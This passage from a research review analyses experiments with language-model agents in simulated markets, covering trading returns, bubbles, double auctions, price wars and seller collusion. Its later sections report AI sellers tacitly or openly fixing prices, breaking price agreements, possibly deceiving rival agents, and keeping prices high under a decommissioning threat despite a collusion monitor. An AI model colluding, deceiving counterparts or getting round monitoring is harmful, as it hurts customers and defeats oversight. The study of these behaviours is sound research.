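where $F$ is a constant that sets how strongly trades move the price. The new price is thus a weighted average of the old price and the price of the deal. Suppose $F$ is 1 and a stock with 1,200 shares stands at 445.60. An agent that buys 100 shares at 460 moves the price to 446.71.

Each day begins in a chat pool, where agents exchange rumours, some of them misleading, about the previous day's trading. The agents then study the stocks and place orders several times during the day. Because of the daily charge on each agent's wealth, holding cash, which earns no dividends, loses money. In versions with a "reflection module", the model scores the day's strategy each night and adds it to a library, then uses the five best and five worst strategies so far to write a new one for the next day.

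The table gives total returns in percent. Some agents saw prices and trades as text, some as charts, and some as both.

| Model | Input | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3 | Text | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek | Text | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Text | 30.4 | 38.9 |
| Gemini-1.5 | Text | 14.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini-1.5 | Charts | 19.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemini-1.5 | Both | 24.0 | 41.3 |
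| GPT-4o | Text | 13.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | Charts | 17.1 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 26.2 | 47.7 |

Every return is positive, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. In the GPT-4o market without reflection, one agent saw only charts, one saw charts and text, and the rest saw only text. If there were nine agents, and the text-only figure is typical of the seven who saw only text, the group gained about 134,500 on a starting total of 900,000.

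Dividends are the obvious source of this gain. The three stocks pay 22, 23 and 25 a share, about 5% to 6% of their prices. One payment on every share comes to 89,400, about a tenth of the agents' starting cash. The daily charge takes some money out, but Ma and colleagues report neither its rate nor how often dividends are paid. Some of the gain may also exist only on paper. In the example above, one purchase of 100 shares raises the quoted value of all 1,200 shares by about 1,330, although no money has entered the market.

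The returns also look more like dividend income than money won from rivals. With reflection and both kinds of input, Gemini-1.5 gained 3.2% a day on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points. Winnings from opponents who keep changing their play would probably vary far more. Reflection also raised every model's returns. Agents in a zero-sum market can't all raise their returns, so they probably learned to hold more dividend-paying shares, which requires adapting to the market's rules but not responding to rivals. *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues, November 2025 version) still describes the market as zero-sum.

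Ma and colleagues also write that "any temporarily optimal strategy is quickly countered". This is plausible because the agents' charts showed how much each rival traded. But neither the main text nor the appendices report how often agents changed strategy, whether a winning strategy stopped winning, or how the agents would fare against an opponent trained to beat them. The runs were also short. The total and daily returns together imply that most lasted ten or eleven trading days.

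The claim would be easy to test. A researcher could save every strategy each night, then put the best one from day 3 into the market as it stood on day 10. If rivals had countered that strategy, it would do worse relative to the market average than it did on day 3.

The strategy library might even make agents slower to counter their rivals. Suppose agents used the same method in rock-paper-scissors against rivals who mostly played paper yesterday. Scissors would score highest and rock lowest. If the rivals have since switched to scissors, agents who follow the library will play scissors, which only ties, and avoid rock, which would win.

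In a further test, a single agent of another model faced a group of LLaMa-3 agents. With text input only and LLaMa-3's return set to 100, DeepSeek scored 135 and GPT-4o 110 without reflection. With reflection, DeepSeek scored 103 and GPT-4o 118. Non-transitive strategies could produce this reversal, but Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could explain it equally well. All the models date from 2024.

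### Agents that keep to their instructions

Few simulated economies have self-evolving agents that can rewrite their own strategies, according to a survey by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*. More often, the designer gives each agent a fixed strategy in its prompt, as Lopez-Lira did.

In two of Lopez-Lira's experiments, eight GPT-4o agents spent 15 rounds trading shares worth 28 each. Two agents had default instructions, two were optimists who believed prices should be higher, two were market makers and two were speculators. The price rose towards 28 when it started at 14, but stayed far above 28 to the end when it started at 56. Selling a share for 56 would have earned 2.80 a round in interest, compared with an average dividend of 1.40 for keeping it.

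Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents correct low prices better than high ones. This may be partly because the group had two optimists and no pessimists. Overpricing may not always last, though. A sample prompt in the same paper shows a price of 56 before trading began and 28 after the first round.

Lopez-Lira also varied the price from a tenth of the share's value to three and a half times its value, kept the rest of the market the same, and recorded what each type of agent did. Value investors mostly bought below the true value and sold above it, while momentum traders paid less attention to value and more to recent price trends. A rival with access to the same model could use this procedure to learn when an agent will buy and how much, provided it could guess the agent's instructions.

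Lopez-Lira's agents followed their instructions even when they lost money, so they did not adapt in response to other traders. This is evidence that strategies can be stable but exploitable, at least among agents with narrow instructions.

The mix of strategies in a simulated market can change because losing traders have less and less money to trade with. This kind of selection can have side effects. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), LLM agents answered arithmetic problems in a market that selected which of them would shape the next generation. When the market rewarded only short answers, the agents' answers became shorter and their accuracy collapsed.

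### Bubbles with one model and with several

Agents have more freedom to adapt if their only instruction is to earn as much as possible. Economists have long given human traders this instruction in a laboratory market prone to bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the asset's value and then crashes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market with LLM agents in *LLM Trading*. The rules are nearly the same as in Ouyang and Sui's market, where a share is worth 14, but trading lasts 30 periods.

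Henning and colleagues first filled each market with 20 copies of one model. The middle column of the table gives the typical distance of the price from 14, measured as the root-mean-square gap. For the average price across 19 human markets, this distance was about 21. The last column gives the average final wealth of each model's agents in three mixed markets, each with four agents from every model.

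| Model | Typical gap from 14, one model | Final wealth, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 680.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 671.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 688.5 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 689.6 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 668.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 674.4 |

Markets in which every trader used the same model behaved quite differently depending on the model. The price stayed near 14 in the Claude and GPT-4o markets. The Grok-2 market had a bubble and a crash, the GPT-3.5 price rose steadily without crashing, and the Gemini price was well below 14 but later recovered. All of these deviations from 14 were small compared with those in markets of human traders.

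Over 30 periods in the mixed markets, trading moved less than 2% of the agents' wealth from one model to another. An agent that never trades starts with 100 in cash and four shares, worth 156 in total, and earns 5% a period on average, so it would finish on average with $156 \times 1.05^{30}$, or about 674. The six models averaged 679, and luck with dividends could easily explain the difference. The best model finished 11 above that average and the worst 10 below it.

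A model that priced the share accurately when trading with its own copies did not necessarily earn more in mixed markets. Mistral had a small bubble and a crash when it traded with itself, but earned the most in the mixed markets. GPT-4o was the second most accurate with its own copies but came fifth. This ranking is weak evidence because it comes from three markets and the gaps were small, but it is what one would expect if the best strategy depends on who else is trading. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the mixed markets, and the third had a noticeable bubble.

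Henning and colleagues concluded that LLM agents are closer to textbook rationality than humans are. But Ouyang and Sui found that agents using 14 newer models tended to sell shares that had gained value and hold those that had lost value, which is known as the disposition effect. The agents also forecast prices mostly from recent returns, and their trades followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors' trades follow theirs.

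This combination makes the agents easier to predict, because their orders depend on their forecasts, which depend on recent prices that everyone can see. Ouyang and Sui also found that the gap between the number of bids and the number of offers predicted the next price change, as it does in human markets. A trader who saw more bids than offers could therefore buy before the price rose.

During bubbles, the agents wrote about following momentum and riding the bubble. Ouyang and Sui found that prompts discouraging these habits shrank the bubbles, while prompts encouraging them made the bubbles larger. As in Lopez-Lira's market, the wording of the owner's prompt had a large effect on how much money an agent might lose.

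### When the best reply is to join in

The best evidence that LLM agents adapt to one another comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. They put 15 models into another classic experiment, in which six participants forecast a share's price for 50 periods. The agents don't trade directly. A formula turns their forecasts into demand for the share and sets the price:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{average forecast of } p_{t+1} + 3}{1.05}.$$

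Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which equals the share's true value of 60. If everyone forecasts more, the price rises too, so their forecasts appear correct. Each agent earns up to 1,300 points a period. It earns less as its forecast error grows, and nothing if the error is more than 7.

Markets of six identical agents fell into three groups. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. Five models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles, some with forecasts close to the maximum of 1,000. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need a model capable enough to project an accelerating trend,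 but not so capable that it works out the true value and keeps to it.

Markets of a single model nearly always ended the same way, but outcomes varied more when different models traded together. Saxena and colleagues ran the same mixture of six models 50 times, with two that produce bubbles, two that forecast the true value, and two in between. A bubble formed in 52% of the runs. In 12% of the runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and a bubble came later. A researcher who stopped those runs halfway might have concluded that the market had settled.

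Saxena and colleagues then put a single newcomer among five Qwen3-14B agents, which always produced a bubble. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, each tested as the newcomer, began by forecasting the true value of 60 but gave it up. If five agents forecast 200 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is 171, so the forecast of 60 earns nothing. GPT-5 Mini first blended the true value with the trend and later followed the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash quickly began to predict the other agents' forecasts.

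| Newcomer | Newcomer's points per period | Each Qwen agent's points per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 |
| None (six Qwen3-14B) | – | – | 6.6 |

Gemini clearly modelled its rivals better. It earned 215 points a period more than GPT-5 Mini, the other newcomer, and the difference is statistically strong over 15 runs. The five Qwen agents together earned about 90 points less with Gemini than with GPT-5 Mini, so more than half of Gemini's advantage came from better forecasts and did not reduce the others' earnings. Saxena and colleagues' description of the result as exploiting less sophisticated agents is therefore only partly right. The game is far from zero-sum, since each of the six agents would have earned 1,300 if all had forecast 60.

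Part of the advantage may also come from memorization of the original 2008 experiment. Gemini sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in the prompt. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of having memorized the experiment.

In rock-paper-scissors, exploiting a player's habit gives that player a reason to drop it. In this forecasting market, though, the best reply to trend followers is to follow the trend too, which strengthens it. Gemini's skill made the bubbles rise and collapse faster. Real markets contain both incentives, since a trader can gain by joining a trend early and by selling to those who join late. So it isn't safe to assume that clever agents will correct one another's mistakes.

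The outcome also depended on the opponent in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where two firms choose how much to produce in each of 100 periods. An LLM agent gradually settled on the equilibrium output against an opponent that always played it, but two LLM agents playing each other settled on prices above the competitive level.

### A market with gains from trade

Convergence is easier to judge when the market has a known equilibrium price and traders have a good reason to trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers each want one unit of a good, and eleven sellers each have one to sell. The buyers' maximum prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, as do the sellers' minimum prices. Each agent knows only its own limit.

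At the competitive equilibrium price of $2.00, supply equals demand, with six buyers wanting to buy and six sellers wanting to sell. The most eager buyer and seller gain $2.50 between them, the next pair $2.00, and so on down to zero for the sixth pair, so the market can create at most $7.50 of gains in a round. The experiment tests whether agents find an equilibrium, and it isn't zero-sum because trading can create gains.

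The market is a double auction, the mechanism most stock exchanges use. A program picks an agent at random up to 300 times a round. The chosen agent may post a better offer than the current best or accept the best offer on the other side. Struski and colleagues ran a five-round experiment ten times for each model. Price dispersion is the standard deviation of trading prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains the traders realised.

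| Traders | Round | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion (%) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 5.5 | $2.33 | 27.6 | 0.79 |
| | 5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.6 | $2.00 | 20.1 | 0.47 |
| | 5 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.4 | $1.94 | 24.7 | 0.83 |
| | 5 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1 | 0.72 |
| Smith's human subjects | 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8 | – |
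| | 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 | – |

By the fifth round, human prices were typically about 7 cents from the equilibrium, while the best model's were about 23 cents away. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose prices moved clearly towards the $2.00 equilibrium. Its efficiency of 0.91 in the last round was the highest of any model in any round. Since it made about six trades by then, most of the missing 9% must have come from the wrong traders making deals, such as a high-cost seller taking the place of a low-cost one.

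The smallest model did best because it was neither too patient nor too hasty. Most agents improved the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 almost always did so, and rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had nearly closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 100 turns, so 300 turns allow about three trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round.

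Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, accepted offers too readily. It accepted when the gap was still about 50 cents, so it traded more, but at widely scattered prices. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted at a gap of about 25 cents, and almost 40% of their improved bids rose by more than 25 cents. These concessions kept trading going, but its sellers were as reluctant to concede as GPT-5.4's, so prices stayed above $2.00.

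Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size, and three models are too few to show one. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a stronger model will bring a market closer to equilibrium. They also leave open whether the models would converge with more rounds.

GPT-5.4 also anchored on opening offers, as models did in the negotiation tests. If the sellers made the first offer, the buyers nearly always opened with the highest price they were willing to pay, and if the buyers went first, the sellers opened with the lowest price they would accept. A rival could exploit this habit to profit in every round, and the other agents would seem to have settled into a stable way of trading.

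Struski and colleagues warn that a price above the competitive level is weak evidence of collusion, because these agents don't reliably reach that level even when they aren't colluding.

### Price wars and dishonest sellers

An undercutting war is the clearest case of counter-adaptation, since each firm's best reply to yesterday's prices is to charge a little less. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates one in a market for goods. Five firms, all running the same model, sell one product for 365 days. Each firm pays $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at a few firms and buy from the cheapest of those.

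When customers compared three firms, 13 of Gemini 3 Flash's 15 firms (87%) and 10 of GPT-5.4's 15 (67%) went bankrupt. The survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6's firms settled at an average price of $1.94, and none failed. Each figure comes from only three runs of five firms, but the gap between the models is too big to be luck alone.

Crashes were worse when customers could compare more firms' prices. If each customer sees only one firm, a price cut wins no customers from rivals. When customers saw all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had instructions to keep prices above cost.

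The simulation's rules also made the firms fragile. Each firm starts with $500 and pays a tax of 5% of its cash, apparently every day. Suppose five firms share 30 customers equally, each customer buys one unit, and a price war has pushed the price to $1.01. Each firm then loses $1.94 a day before tax, so its $500 would last about 258 days without the tax but only about 52 with it. Without the tax, firms would have much more time to notice that the price war was losing everyone money.

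Karten and colleagues tried to stop the crashes by adding "stabilizing firms", which were prompted to hold their price whatever competitors did. This helped when customers saw only one firm, but much less when they saw three. More than 80% of GPT-5.4's firms failed when three of the five had these instructions, compared with 67% when none did. A firm that never responds to price cuts is easy to exploit, because a rival can charge one cent less and take every customer who sees both prices. A high price floor also makes customers pay more.

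In the study's second market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and up to nine of the sellers are false identities run by one dishonest seller. This seller advertises poor cars as good ones, and whenever an identity's reputation drops below 0.3, it replaces that identity with a new one that starts at 0.8. With three false identities, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids.

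The false identities had average reputations between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers had nearly perfect ones, but buyers made little systematic use of the difference. Prompting buyers to check the price and the seller's reputation against the description cut dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30%.

Karten and colleagues warn that markets of such agents could reach "deceptive equilibria", but their experiment doesn't show that one formed. They built the dishonest strategy into the market and never tested whether the seller would have earned more by changing it. The experiment is better evidence that buyers have exploitable habits, because they kept losing money to a trick they had the information to avoid.

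Training helped more than prompts did. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a stabilizing firm. Its untrained competitors then survived 68% of the time, up from 0%. But the opponents in training were frozen copies of the original model, so they never learned to undercut the new firm. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested it against agents that keep adapting.

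## Experiments on price-fixing among language-model sellers

Sellers are not in a zero-sum game with one another, because they can all gain at the buyers' expense if they all charge more. Collusion is therefore easier among sellers than between two traders, and most experiments on collusion between LLM agents use sellers. In Agent Bazaar, however, many firms cut their prices until they went bankrupt, though all of them would have earned more by keeping prices up.

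Several of these experiments share one simulated market, which economists first used to study older pricing programs. Each product costs $1 to make. Cheaper products attract more customers, but not everyone switches to the cheapest, and some people buy nothing when prices are high. Out of 100 customers, seller $i$ gets

$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

where $p_i$ is its price. With two sellers, the Nash equilibrium price for a single round is about $1.47. Each seller then serves 47 customers and earns $22.29. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.92, lose a quarter of all customers, and still earn $33.75 from each product.

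A seller who cheats while its rival charges $1.92 earns the most, about $41, by charging about $1.66, which leaves the rival with $20. If the sellers hold their prices until one cheats and then compete forever, as in the Kyle market, they can sustain the monopoly price when a dollar next round is worth at least 39 cents today. Kyle's informed traders needed 53 cents. A cartel also raises the sellers' profit by more, 51% above the competitive level compared with 12.5% for the traders, and the sellers can see each other's prices exactly.

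### Two sellers and two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. It also kept two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights. The agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that their rival was a program. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

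The experiments compared two prompts, both of which made the user's long-run profit the top priority. The "profit prompt" also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and noted that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

In 21 runs with each prompt, prices were above the Nash price. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt test with GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average and earned $27.19 a round, a profit about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

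The prompt's wording also affects prices in at least one other model, though that model sets high prices less reliably. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of runs and the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash level.

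Fish and colleagues also told agents that profit now is better than profit later. The average price fell only slightly, from $1.689 to $1.685. Being less patient should make collusion harder for rational sellers, but theory doesn't clearly predict a lower price, because sellers only slightly less patient than before could still sustain the monopoly price.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the agents' plans for the phrase "price war". It appeared in only 239 of 88,419 sentences, and 221 of those were about avoiding a price war. They then rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with one of these sentences, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about 4 cents. The written plans therefore affect prices, although the effect was only about 5% of the monopolist's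 markup and the procedure also erased the agent's other notes.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit prompt, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round charged about 1 cent less itself. Agents also stick partly to their own last price, so a permanent cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price by about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the punishment looks too small to deter price cuts. If both sellers charged $1.80 and one permanently cut to $1.62, the rival would drop only to about $1.76 by these estimates, and the seller that cut would earn about $35 a round instead of $33. However, the estimates describe ordinary rounds. Agents might react differently to a large, deliberate cut, and only an experiment that forces one can test this.

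The same researchers also tested an auction, which is closer to trading. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its bid. Competition should push bids to the item's full value. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit. When the prompt stressed that higher bids win more often, each kept 0.6%. The bidders gained at the auctioneer's expense, as colluding traders would gain at a market maker's expense.

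### Four sellers running different models

Competing firms may well use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such a mix with four sellers in the same kind of market. With four sellers, each earns $8.15 per 100 customers at the competitive price of $1.33 and $20.11 at the monopoly price of $2.05. Undercutting pays better than it does with two sellers. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can earn about $35 by charging $1.60, so the monopoly price can last only if sellers value a dollar next round at 56 cents or more today.

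Lee used a cheap model from each of four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers, either all using the same model, split evenly between two models, or each using a different one, which gave 11 compositions. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds, without messages. The collusion index in the table measures profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly outcome. A market counts as settled if sellers changed prices in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

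| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
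| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

A low index doesn't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profit because they charged so much that customers left.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a gap that chance could explain. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. None of the differences between particular pairs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect of pairing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of runs collected a day apart.

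Gemini led prices up mainly by starting high. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving. After that, Gemini sellers changed price in only 8% of rounds and Claude sellers in 3%. When a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own prices in the next round only about a fifth of the time.

Other sellers collected most of the benefit. In markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. Gemini rarely responded to the 6-cent difference, which gave each DeepSeek seller about $3.30 more per 100 customers each round. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT, with no rock-paper-scissors cycle.

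A firm that uses Gemini would therefore have a reason to switch to DeepSeek, but it could be worse off if every firm did. The Gemini sellers in that pairing earned about $15 each, while sellers in all-DeepSeek markets earned about $11. High prices in a mixed market may depend on owners not noticing that their own agent gives up profit by keeping prices high.

### What makes high prices fall

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one difference between sellers at a time. Their agents ran a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the two-seller market for up to 1,000 rounds, with 10 runs per condition. The prompt set each agent's patience by specifying how much weight to give future profit.

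| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 |
| Two that care only about the current round | $1.47 |
| One patient, one that cares only about the current round | $1.62 |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | $1.58 |
| One 32-billion and one 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 |

Prices fell considerably when the sellers differed in patience or in access to data, but not when they differed in model size. In theory, collusion collapses completely when one seller cares only about the current round, because that seller always cheats. In a typical run, however, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. At those prices they earn about $26 and $30 a round, both more than the $22 they would earn at competitive prices. As in Lee's markets, the seller that charged more earned less.

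Seeing the rival's prices matters because nobody can punish a cheat without noticing it. If a seller notices its rival's cheating with probability $\rho$, the monopoly price is sustainable when

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho(\pi^C-\pi^N)},$$

where $\delta$ and the three profits mean the same as they did for Kyle's traders. With this market's figures, the threshold is 0.39 if sellers notice every cheat, 0.56 if they notice half, and 0.87 if they notice one in ten. Traders on an exchange who can't see who placed which order are closer to the last case.

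Keppo and colleagues also added sellers and concluded that more competition breaks up collusion. But they compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. Using the demand formula to calculate the competitive price for each number of sellers gives a different result.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Gap | Average rounds until prices converged |
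|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | never within 1,000 |

With three sellers, the average price was exactly the three-seller monopoly price of $2.00. Five sellers never agreed on a price, but even the lowest price at the end was about 15% above the competitive level, compared with the 3% that Keppo and colleagues report. Adding sellers made it harder for prices to converge, and the fourth and fifth sellers lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

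When the LLM agent faced a Q-learning program that had already trained against another Q-learning program, the two never converged, and the lower of their final prices averaged between $1.51 and $1.58. The LLM agent held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The Q-learning program kept switching between prices, and the LLM agent eventually lowered its price too.

The opponent mattered just as much in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, where firms choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. GPT-4 found the Nash equilibrium against a rival that always played it, and in three runs against a program that always chose the best response to the previous round. Two GPT-4 agents produced far less when they played each other, sometimes only half the equilibrium quantity, and their average prices across nine runs ranged from 110% to over 180%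 of the equilibrium level.

With five GPT-4 firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four largest firms restricted their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and at times earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. Replacing the two largest firms with best-response programs brought prices almost back to the Nash level. A seller that always chooses its most profitable response can therefore undo collusion, at least if it is big enough.

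The way an owner asks an agent for a price can change the result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. In that market, undercutting by a cent nearly doubles a colluding seller's profit, and most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost. LLM agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose one price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead received a summary of their results every 25 rounds and wrote down probabilities for a range of prices.

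When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two designs, prices could keep cycling while staying well above cost. The agent that chose single prices set a high one, and its rival learned to stay just below it. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again.

### When sellers can talk

Agents that can exchange messages may agree on prices openly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In some sessions, every seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

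| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| GPT-4.1, without messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages and pressure to raise profits | $96.26 | $378 |
| GPT-4.1, with messages and monitoring for collusion | $86.24 | $365 |

Messages raised sellers' asking prices and made them more alike, but the sellers didn't earn more. They held out for higher prices and lost sales. Dividing the profit by the average gain per trade suggests about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The profit estimates are uncertain because each comes from ten sessions and their ranges overlap.

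Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so the buyers' and sellers' values don't determine how they split the $20 gain from each trade. A price of $96 shows that the sellers bargained hard, but doesn't by itself establish that they colluded. The messages and the agents' private reasoning are better evidence of collusion. A second model scored the reasoning for signs of coordination and gave higher scores when sellers could talk.

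In a separate comparison with messages switched on, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. Claude lowered its price more readily to make a sale. Groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 and had the highest average profit, $638, though the ranges overlap again.

The pressure came from a message in the prompt, supposedly from the company's chief executive, that threatened to decommission an agent that didn't maintain healthy margins. Prices under this pressure averaged $96.16, and adding a monitor that could revoke trading licences for collusion made almost no difference to them. Without the pressure, the monitor lowered prices by about $4.

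The effect of simply telling sellers not to collude also varies. In Garra's market, the instruction lowered prices but left them above the Nash level, while deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost.

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each model runs a competing vending machine business and can write to the others. In a July 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed on minimum prices and then broke the agreements, reportedly 11 times for Opus 5, twice for Sol and once for Kimi K3. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment from earlier in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, in which models also used the available means of communication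 to collude.

The count of broken truces is hard to interpret without the number of truces each model made. A model that proposes most of the agreements has the most chances to break one. Each broken truce also began as an agreement to fix prices, so a high count isn't evidence that a model prefers to compete.

Three explanations for a breach of a price agreement predict different evidence. If competition is breaking up the cartel, prices should fall towards cost and stay there. If the cartel is merely unstable, the agents should make a new agreement and prices should recover, as they do in Green and Porter's model when firms restrict output again after a price war. Customers would then pay high prices much of the time. If an agent was deceiving the others, its private notes should show that it planned to undercut them before it agreed to the minimum price.

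A seller can profit greatly from a price-fixing agreement it doesn't intend to keep. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller earns about $8 a round under competition, $20 in an honest cartel and $35 by cheating while the others keep to the agreement. The cheater gains at the other sellers' expense, and customers may benefit for a while. The contest's list of broken truces isn't enough to distinguish between the three explanations, but the full record of prices and notes could be.

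### Collusion or poor play

High prices may also come from agents that set prices badly. In the laboratory market with buyers and sellers described earlier, LLM agents often missed the competitive price without colluding. Some GPT-5-mini sellers also set prices far from the best ones for their instructions. The patient pair in Keppo and colleagues' study charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. By the demand formula, each seller earned about $24 a round, slightly more than the $22 from competing and far less than the $34 from acting as a cartel. Pairs told to care only about the current round charged $1.05, which earns about a tenth of the competitive profit.

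In 14 of 20 runs, Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers drifted to prices between $2.80 and $3.20. Their plans contained a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices but no profit calculation, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last.

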